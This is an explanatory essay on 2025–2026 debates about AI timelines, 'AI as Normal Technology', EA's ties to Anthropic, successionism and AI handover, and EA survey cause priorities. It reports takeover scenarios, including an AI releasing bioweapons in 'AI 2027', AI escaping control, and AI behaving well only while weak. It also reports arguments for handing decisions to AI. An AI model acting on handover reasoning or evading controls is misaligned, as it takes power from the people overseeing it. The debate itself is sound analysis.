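Several newspapers reported in January 2026 that "AI 2027" had pushed back its forecast for the end of humanity. Its authors complained that the reports made the change look larger than it was by comparing the year they had originally considered most likely with their new medians. Kokotajlo had moved his median later by about two and a half years since publication. Lifland had moved his earlier by almost thirty years between 2021 and the scenario's release.

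Their uncertainty was also much wider than the headlines suggested. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published on 31 December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. The new model predicted a superhuman coder about five years later than the old one did. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before that point. The old model did not account for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out, and it contained a bug.

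The new model also has weaknesses. It has 33 parameters, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one of them could move the forecast date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether the length of the tasks AI can handle grows faster than exponentially.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected.

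By August 2026 they had a simpler way to make the forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) start from how much AI speeds up programmers now. Kokotajlo's median guess was that it made them twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their unaided speed. He thought an automated coder would correspond to a speed of 20, a gain of 19, and that the gain was doubling every five months:

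log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The present speed-up is hard to measure, and the estimates he considered ran from 1.04 times, roughly his lower bound, to 4 times, from a survey of Anthropic's staff. With the other numbers unchanged, the lowest estimate gives spring 2030 and the highest gives autumn 2027. So even someone who thinks today's AI provides very little speed-up would get a date only about two years later, provided the gain keeps doubling.

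They also estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. They thought they had been right about coding in early 2026 but wrong to expect China to merge its AI projects by the middle of that year. Their latest dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a law that slowed it down wouldn't prove them wrong.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades

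Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that rapid progress in a laboratory would produce equally rapid change outside it. They distinguish invention, which produces new methods such as large language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products. People and firms then have to adopt the products, and institutions may need new rules, habits and ways of organising work before use can spread through society. They argue that each of these steps has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

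"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main precedent for a slow economic impact from AI. Electricity's benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first generating station. Replacing steam engines with electric motors didn't help factories much. The gains came when owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

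The need for safety slows progress further. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in its own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. The program AlphaZero could teach itself to play games in hours because its mistakes did no harm, but developers of self-driving cars have needed more than two decades because they can't let cars crash in order to learn.

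"AI as Normal Technology" also distinguishes between using AI and depending on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

"AI as Normal Technology" makes another main argument, that superintelligence is "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Narayanan and Kapoor think that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they compare AI with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

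On this basis, "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It gives little weight to experiments in which AI persuades someone to donate £20 to charity, because people often do that anyway. This makes the prediction about persuasion hard to test, since a convincing experiment might require AI to talk people into harming themselves.

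Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They would prevent a loss of control by limiting the power given to capable systems, with audits, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. They expect a growing share of human work to be this kind of supervision.

The comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on the human contributing something. The paper admits that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but says few important tasks are like that. *AI 2027* expects AI research to become like chess in this respect.

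### Alexander's reply

Alexander replied for his co-authors later in 2025, in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argued that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, so it was a mistake to judge by cautious hospitals. There was still no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study had found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year.

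These figures count users, so they don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's point about hours. Alexander replied that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. His stronger argument was that the scenario barely depends on ordinary firms adopting AI. In the scenario, the intelligence explosion happens inside AI companies, which start using their own models at once, so it wouldn't slow down even if the rest of the economy took 40 years to adapt.

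He observed that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours. He thought self-driving cars had taken so long because current AI needs far more data than people do, and he saw no reason why that should always be true. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles doubted that data was the only obstacle. Learners steer correctly without instruction, even though the right movement is counterintuitive, so the reader suggested that evolution may have given them abilities that programmers can't easily copy.

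Alexander also defended the word "superintelligence". He argued that intelligence can be compared when the gap is large enough. Nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. Alexander also saw no reason why human ability should be the ceiling, just as the fastest runner's top speed of 25 miles an hour doesn't limit how fast other things in the universe can go.

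The same reader noticed that Alexander's examples are evidence against a rapid takeoff. Runners keep breaking records by smaller and smaller margins, and ships haven't grown exponentially since the *Titanic*. AI may be able to far surpass the best humans, but that doesn't establish how quickly it will.

Alexander agreed that AI would take over research gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. He compared the process to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but a bad place to ski. He ended by calling Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies".

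### What the two sides agreed on

In July 2025 several of the authors attended a workshop where they spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they failed. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) then published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* authors, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It uses "strong AGI" for AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that:

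- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but strong AGI would not be normal if someone built and deployed it within the next decade;
- AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029;
- strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, but AI will matter at least as much as the internet;
- alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned and not let current systems control nuclear weapons or government decisions;
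- AI developers should disclose their safety measures and face independent audits, and governments should hire people who understand the technology;
- it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, but rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous.

Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looks doubtful for mathematics, since Genewein and colleagues listed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations among AI's achievements in 2026. Kokotajlo has also since moved his median for AGI to about the middle of 2029, so he now only just agrees with the prediction.

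The remaining disagreements are mostly about what happens after the next few years:

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| How could strong AGI arise? | AI automates AI research, and progress accelerates sharply | Only through a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace |
| What do benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence that AI research is close to automation | High scores don't mean that the job itself is easy to automate |
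| When will AI stop failing at simple errands? | Probably within ten years | Probably much later |
| What would keep strong AGI safe? | Alignment, because other controls would eventually fail | Many kinds of control, with alignment as a help |

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

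One of their sharper policy disputes, which the statement doesn't mention, is over whether to try to stop powerful AI from spreading. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor reject such attempts, arguing that they would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave society less resilient. Alexander replied that these measures would mostly restrict large companies and rogue states, and could even help open-source developers.

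### "The missing quadrant"

Alexander had complained that the 2025 essay treated self-improving AI, which he considered the main disagreement, as something of a side issue. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will do more to set the pace. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, similarly describes AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

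Their new essay also describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. AI can practise coding without a human judge because a program either passes its tests or fails them, but choosing a promising research direction is much harder to score. If the chasm persists, the loop in *AI 2027* could stall. In the scenario, AI becomes good enough at judging open-ended work by March 2027 to train itself on many more kinds of task.

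The August update mentions preliminary results in which the model Opus 5 matched expert humans at choosing research directions. This suggests that research judgement may not limit AI for long, but the tasks in that test were checkable.

### Pinker's essay and the people it describes

The psychologist Steven Pinker is more sceptical. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that people who fear superintelligence confuse intelligence with motivation, because a machine can be very good at achieving goals without wanting to dominate anyone. He also objected to treating intelligence as a power that can solve any problem, since knowledge comes from testing ideas against the world. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about experiments. Pinker's objection about motives is weaker against Bostrom, who already allows for a machine with almost any goal.

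In the autumn of 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, and returned to the subject in Quillette in November. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones to kill the survivors. Pinker adds that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

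Pinker's quotations are accurate, but he is misleading about the date. After saying that Alexander has given no dates for extinction, he writes that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the authors' most likely year when they published. The note he quotes from is about when someone will build AGI, not extinction. In the ending he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030. He does mention that the authors' medians were later than 2027. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median even for the automation of coding was mid-2028.

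The range of probabilities comes from two posts by Alexander. Pinker took the higher figure, one in three, from a post in which Alexander explained why he was less of a doomer than some other people. In his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Alexander put his p(doom) below 25%. Even at one in three, humanity would be twice as likely to survive as to die out. Alexander therefore doesn't expect the extinction ending, though Pinker is right that his estimate is a real forecast of a serious danger.

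### Sudden and gradual change inside the AI risk community

People who worry about AI also disagree about how fast it will improve once it can do AI research. The AI Futures Project's own models show how much depends on one number, the time each doubling of the progress multiplier takes compared with the doubling before it. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first took a year, all the later ones together would fit into a little over two more years:

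1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 years

Physical limits would end the process long before infinitely many doublings, but progress would be explosive until then. But in the median case of the December 2025 model, if AI improved only at choosing experiments, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last, so the tenth would take more than five times as long as the first. Doublings sped up in only 38% of the simulations. The full model is faster than this simple version because it also includes more computing power and better coding.

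Lifland, a lead author of *AI 2027*, gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of an automated coder, which leaves a 40% chance that it takes longer or never comes. Paul Christiano has long argued for gradual progress, and Buck Shlegeris thinks powerful but weaker AI may be in use for years before superintelligence. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from Shlegeris's organisation, Redwood Research, forecasts that events will have clearly falsified Anthropic's prediction by the middle of 2027. It still forecasts that AI might double the speed of research engineering inside the leading companies by early that year. All of them expect change on a scale of years, which is far faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

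Some animal advocates are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. *The future will be weirder than that*, a post on the EA Forum, criticizes many people in animal welfare for treating AI as a powerful but normal technology, like the steam engine, and planning for how it will affect factory farming. The post gives only its writer's impression of how common this is. The writer thinks they are preparing for a future that won't happen, because either AI progress will slow down or superintelligence will make the world so strange that factory farms don't survive.

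## The charge that effective altruists are too willing to build superintelligence

Pinker, Narayanan and Kapoor think the fear of superintelligence is exaggerated. Other critics share the fear but complain that effective altruists don't act on it. They say that a movement whose members believe AI could kill everyone has supplied staff and money to a company that is trying to build superintelligence. They also say that some members would be content to let AI run the world afterwards.

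### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for public figures to sign. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta did.

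The sentence doesn't say what anyone should do about the risk, so people could sign it whether they wanted to stop building AI or to build it first.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which plex (2025) shared on the EA Forum that October, is much more specific. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement has more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Future of Life Institute organised it, and the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names Hinton and Bengio again, along with Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak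 and the actor Stephen Fry.

No chief executive of an American frontier AI company signed, although Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, says he personally invited all of them.

Altman and Amodei didn't contradict themselves by signing only the first statement. A person can think the risk of extinction from AI deserves as much attention as nuclear war and still consider a prohibition the wrong remedy, as MacAskill did when he called Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed ban a distraction. But signing the second statement would have meant asking governments to outlaw what their own companies are working towards, so business interests could also explain their refusals. Signatures are also a poor guide to what ordinary employees believe. Tegmark reports that someone at a leading company told him he would sign if he weren't worried about his career.

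### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark used the second statement to divide the AI safety community into two camps. People in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They think somebody will build it anyway, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so it had better be their own company or country. People in Camp B say "don't race", because a superintelligence might escape control, take power from humanity or kill everyone.

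Tegmark thinks the camps also differ on regulation. Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines, which a manufacturer can't sell until independent experts have approved the clinical trials. He expects such standards to leave room for powerful AI tools that cure diseases and raise productivity. They would block superintelligence until someone showed it was safe, which may never happen.

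The user who reposted this on the EA Forum concluded "with dismay" that most of EA is in Camp A, or at least that the vast majority of its money, power and influence is. The user had largely stopped identifying as an effective altruist for that reason, and asked for counterexamples. Another user replied with a poll of Forum users on what should happen to AGI, which had received 39 votes:

| Preferred policy | Share | Votes |
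|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 |
| Pause AI now in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 21% | 8 |
| Some other regulation | 31% | 12 |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 |
| Accelerate in a safe US lab | 5% | 2 |

Of the poll's 39 respondents, 23 (59%) wanted to stop AI, pause it now or pause it at some threshold, and only two wanted to accelerate it. The user who ran the poll saw more evidence that EA wants to pause AI than that EA wants to accelerate it.

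The person who had complained was pleased but did not change their mind, because their complaint was about money and influence. No large donor had voted, and neither had anyone representing Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Centre for Effective Altruism or the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Only one voter was among the 25 users with the most karma, the Forum's score for well-received contributions. The share of people who hold a view can differ enormously from the share of money they control. If 38 of the voters gave $5,000 a year each and the other gave $5 million, that one voter would control 96% of the money.

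Thirty-nine volunteers are also weak evidence of what ordinary members think. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on the 59%. The answer options also don't match Tegmark's camps. Someone who would pause at a threshold might be happy to race until then. The twelve who chose other regulation might want the binding standards that Tegmark associates with Camp B.

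The claim about money has even less support, since the person who made it did not list donors and their views. On the Forum, one effective altruist who wants faster AI development complained that slowing it down had become a "sacred" value that united much of the community more strongly than its other values did. This is only one unhappy dissenter's impression, but it is some evidence that the community's ordinary members were not mostly in Camp A.

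### The case for building it carefully

These critics usually have Anthropic in mind. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that careful AI can also succeed commercially.

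Made-up numbers can show what this strategy depends on. Suppose that superintelligence from a careless company carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and that a careful company would reduce this to 20%. If the careful company enters the race and has a 30% chance of finishing first, the overall risk is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.27

By entering, the careful company has removed three percentage points of risk, but a new competitor may also make everyone hurry. If the haste adds more than three points to the risk from every company, the careful company has made the world more dangerous by entering.

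Now suppose that the careful people campaign for a prohibition instead. If the campaign has a one in ten chance of succeeding, and success would remove the whole 30% risk, it also lowers the expected risk by three percentage points. So two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still support different strategies, because one puts the odds of a prohibition at 5% and the other at 20%. The calculation ignores the possibility that a respected company's presence in the race makes a prohibition harder to win, so it favors the company more than Tegmark would.

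In June 2026 Anthropic also said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The following month, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. By 28 July the statement had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, including Amodei. Tegmark's division has no obvious place for people who are racing while asking governments to make it possible to stop. However, they want an option to pause, whereas the 2025 statement asks for a prohibition now.

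Some people at Anthropic found this position impossible to defend. On 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe the surge of attention that followed, which grew when the heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes him as putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. People outside the company were more shocked that Hubinger stayed despite this belief than by Coxon's resignation.

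### Financial and personal ties to Anthropic

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have become too close to the companies building AI and too willing to let AI decide humanity's future. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead.

Anthropic has close ties to effective altruism and the AI safety community. Nolan writes that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many also came from effective altruism. Billionaires allied with the safety community were early investors, and 80,000 Hours kept recommending the company to engineers after it turned to commercial products. Joe Carlsmith led the Open Philanthropy team that investigated how much is at stake in advanced AI. Someone summarised the team's early hypotheses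 as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining the company to help design Claude's character.

Anthropic's share sale made these ties much more valuable. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) complains that Anthropic now employs many new millionaires and billionaires who are effective altruists, openly or not, or are at least curious about the movement.

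Priya, a hypothetical employee, owns 0.01% of the company and has pledged 80% of her shares to AI safety charities. At a valuation of $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's market value by late November, her shares are worth $100 million and her pledge $80 million. If governments prohibited superintelligence and the company lost 90% of its value, the pledge would be worth $8 million. A charity that depended on Priya would lose $72 million if it campaigned successfully for a prohibition. Priya and the charity's director may both be entirely sincere, but they have a reason to find arguments against a prohibition more convincing than they otherwise would.

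Carlsmith wrote that he would try to arrange his finances so that he remained comfortable with leaving Anthropic or seeing its shares fall, and acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A LessWrong commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would take shares at all. The commenter argued that someone who helps decide what Claude should be like ought not to lose a fortune if he concludes that the model is unsafe.

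A conflict of interest gives people a reason to be biased but doesn't show how biased they are. Many of Anthropic's early staff worried about AI long before they owned shares, and may have joined because they already believed in building AI carefully. Money could then have made it harder for them to change their minds, which is a weaker charge than saying they hold their views because of the money. It is also unclear how much of AI safety still belongs to EA. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill reports that many people who work on AI safety and governance seem to regard EA as a legacy movement that may wither away. He wants EA to adopt the mission of making the transition to a world with AGI go well.

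Williams's publisher isn't neutral either. His article appeared in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Frontiers*, a day after the Center helped launch an attack on Anthropic called the MisAnthropic Statement. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the company as hurrying to be first with self-improving AI despite its own warnings that such AI could slip out of human control and leave too much power in too few hands. The Center had collected Amodei's signature in 2023, three years before it campaigned against his company. This doesn't make Williams wrong, but his article and the statement don't count as two independent verdicts.

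More than 1,000 people signed the statement, and not all of them want AI to slow down. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists Beff Jezos among the signatories. He is the pseudonymous founder of effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, is closer to Williams's position. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

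Other critics accuse EA of the opposite. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student newspaper *The Stanford Review*, alleges that effective altruists used political committees, charities and research groups in a premeditated campaign for a government-mandated slowdown. It appeared the month after the Trump administration attacked Anthropic over its links to the movement. Neither Wang's accusation nor Williams's describes the whole movement, but both could be right about different people, since some effective altruists fund campaigns against the AI race while others take part in it.

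### Successionism and handover

Williams's other complaint, that EA is too open to handing the future to AI, is about what people want to happen after superintelligence exists. Broadly, successionism is the view that AI could replace humanity as the main shaper of the future and that this could be good. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a narrower definition from the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel, in which successionists believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir, that trying to align it with human values is wrong, and that people should give it the world even if humanity dies out.

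Critics often run together several different views:

| View | What happens to humans | What the AI must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting any successor | They may die out | More capable than humans |
| Welcoming a worthy successor | They may die out | Able to carry on what humans value |
| Becoming the successor | They merge with machines or upload their minds | Willing to help them do it |
| Handover | They survive but no longer decide | Wise and benevolent |

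If AI killed everyone and filled the galaxy with factories in which nothing felt anything, someone who accepts any successor would have no complaint, because intelligence would have spread to the stars. But someone who wants a worthy successor would call this a catastrophe, and might accept only a civilisation of machines that had friendships, made discoveries and enjoyed their lives. The two would also disagree about policy today, because the person who wants a worthy successor needs alignment research to succeed and could consistently support a long pause to get it right.

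Torres thinks the word "successionism" hides how many people want something else to replace humans. Torres argues that many in Silicon Valley who reject successionism still want posthumans to take over from biological humans, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of themselves.

The best-known defenders of the more extreme views aren't effective altruists. In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to a world run by digital minds. Musk seems to have since moved toward Page's view. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes him calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Teslo has heard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced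 them, but doesn't think this view is common.

*Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks 2026) places the danger closer to EA, among utilitarians at AI companies who imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. A utilitarian could reach that conclusion from Bostrom's numbers. If the Virgo Supercluster could hold 10^38 minds, ten billion humans would be one in 10^28 of them, and whether those minds were happy would matter vastly more to the total than whether any of them were human. *No Easy Eutopia* has a similar implication, since it would accept a large risk of extinction for a good chance of a near-best future. But the same arithmetic gives a utilitarian a strong reason to fear that the wrong AIs will replace humanity, because a galaxy of unfeeling machines would contain no happiness and a galaxy of suffering ones would be worse than an empty one.

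There is better evidence that people in and around EA favour handover. Scott Alexander has written that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggested that someone could simply ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. An essay in Forethought's newsletter also argues for handing decisions to AIs that reflect philosophically, on the grounds that they are likely to be wiser and more virtuous than people, quicker to handle the decisions of an intelligence explosion, and less prone to terrible moral mistakes.

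Teslo's main objections are that nobody knows how to establish that an AI is benevolent, and that most of humanity would never have consented to its rule. The first objection is especially damaging to Alexander's version. If Bensinger is right that an AI too weak to take over may behave well only because it is weak, years of good behaviour before the handover would be poor evidence of how it would behave afterwards. Alexander could accept this and say that his condition hasn't been met, but his view would then apply to an ideal case and have little bearing on what anyone should do with a real system.

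In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill argued against aiming for a specific utopia, because people don't know what the best future is and could lock in mistakes they can't yet see. He still expects someone to build superintelligence, and thinks a coalition of democracies would do it more safely than any single actor.

### How many people want a handover

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls the view mainstream in EA and cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports it, with a higher share inside the companies. *Handing over humanity* draws heavily on conversations in San Francisco, where Teslo had moved only three weeks before publishing it. Those conversations are enough to show that serious people hold the view, but they don't establish how many do.

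The answer also depends on what counts as support. Teslo's essay opens with a man at a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. He says this is "not my preferred outcome" but much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Nearly anybody would prefer a kind ruler to extinction, but far fewer might prefer one to continued human government, and a person can expect such a ruler without wanting one. An estimate of 30 to 40% could be far too low or far too high, depending on which of these attitudes counts as support. The same ambiguity affects surveys of AI risk, because people disagree about whether life under such a ruler would count as permanent disempowerment.

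In late November 2026, Amodei denied that he or Anthropic supports a handover. Williams replied that this was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) mentions two pieces of evidence of this kind. One is a 2023 Anthropic slide with a vision of "utopia ruled by God in a box". The other is Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which, on Zhou's reading, AI does everything essential while humans enjoy the benefits.

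The slide shows that somebody at Anthropic had considered the idea three years earlier, but not that the company planned to act on it. And machines could do all the essential work without ruling. As long as the machines didn't stop them, people who no longer had jobs could still vote, own the machines and switch them off.

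## What members said in the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey

Critics who say that racing or handover is mainstream in EA have mostly relied on conversations and prominent people's writing. The Effective Altruism Survey is open to anyone in the movement. Its questions are mainly about which causes deserve money and effort, so the answers can show whether members are preoccupied with AI, but not what they expect superintelligence to do.

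The survey began in 2014, according to *Effective Altruism Survey*, an EA Forum page that lists its results. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and their funders, now runs it. The 2024 survey is still the latest. There was none in 2025, and the researchers planned the next full one for 2026 but had published no results from it by autumn 2026.

The newest answers are about two years old. The survey opened on 9 December 2024, before *AI 2027* or Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, and long before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

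### Who answers and what they are asked

*Please Take the EA Survey 2024* invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or was engaged with it "however loosely". The main part of the survey took about ten minutes, and one randomly chosen respondent would win $1,000 to give to charity.

The survey had 2,078 respondents, from a movement with tens of thousands of followers. About 69% of respondents were men and 75% were white, and their average age was 32. About 70% leaned left politically, and nearly half were vegan or vegetarian.

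There is no list of all effective altruists from which to draw a random sample, so nobody knows how well the respondents represent the rest. The researchers suspect that less engaged members are less likely to respond. *EA Survey 2024*, their report on where members live, adds that local leaders in the movement's hubs may be good at getting people to take part, which can make a hub seem to grow or shrink when it hasn't.

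About 1,850 people answered the questions on causes. For each cause they chose one of five levels:

1. it should get no resources;
2. it should get some resources;
3. it should get significant resources, but less than the top priorities;
4. it should be a near-top priority;
5. it should be the top priority.

Respondents could give the highest rating to more than one cause. In 2019, about one in six respondents who named a top priority named more than one, according to Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*.

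### What respondents put first

AI risks and global health came out level at the top:

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

Climate change divided people more. About 35% of respondents put it at or near the top, and 38% would give it little or nothing.

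More respondents gave AI the highest rating than gave it to any other cause, so critics are right that AI is central to the movement. But about two thirds of respondents did not give AI the highest rating, and roughly 30% did not rate it near the top.

The researchers also asked how EA should divide its resources. On average, respondents gave 35.0% to longtermist causes, 36.6% to near-term work for humans, 24.3% to near-term work for animals and 10.0% to anything else. These averages add up to more than 100% because each one excludes respondents who left that category blank.

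The longtermist share isn't all for AI, because it also covers other global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics. A smaller survey, which about 600 people took between December 2023 and January 2024, separated them. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, report these average allocations:

| Cause | Share of resources |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | 29.7% |
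| AI risks | 23.2% |
| Farm animal welfare | 18.7% |
| Other existential risks | 16.0% |
| Wild animal welfare | 5.1% |
| Other causes | 7.3% |

If these respondents had controlled the movement's budget, they would have spent less than a quarter of it on AI and slightly more on animals.

### How AI rose to the top

In 2015, global health was clearly the leading cause. Ratings for AI risks and animal welfare have risen steadily since the survey first included them, and they were the only ratings to rise between 2022 and 2024. Most others peaked around 2020. The researchers suggest that the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the fall in EA funding after 2021 may all have affected the ratings.

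In 2019, 62% of respondents considered global poverty a top or near-top priority, and somewhat under half said the same of AI. By 2024 both figures were about 70%. Since people can rate several causes highly, support for AI could rise on this measure without support for global health falling.

Some of the change came from people who changed their minds. In 2019, 42% of those who answered the question said they favoured a different cause from when they joined. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. Roughly 23% of those who answered (0.42 × 0.54) had therefore switched to the long-term future and existential risk since joining.

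Changes in who belongs to the movement and who answers the survey can also affect the results. The researchers couldn't find about three quarters of the 2022 respondents in the 2024 data. Some may have answered with a different email address, but many probably left the movement or skipped the survey. The number of people answering the questions on causes fell from about 3,000 to about 1,850. If people who cared most about climate change were the most likely to stop answering, AI's relative position would improve even if nobody had changed their mind.

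### Whether the long-term future matters most

Since 2022 the researchers have also asked whether respondents agree with several ideas common in EA. One is strong longtermism, the view that for anyone trying to do good, nothing matters more than how their actions affect the very distant future.

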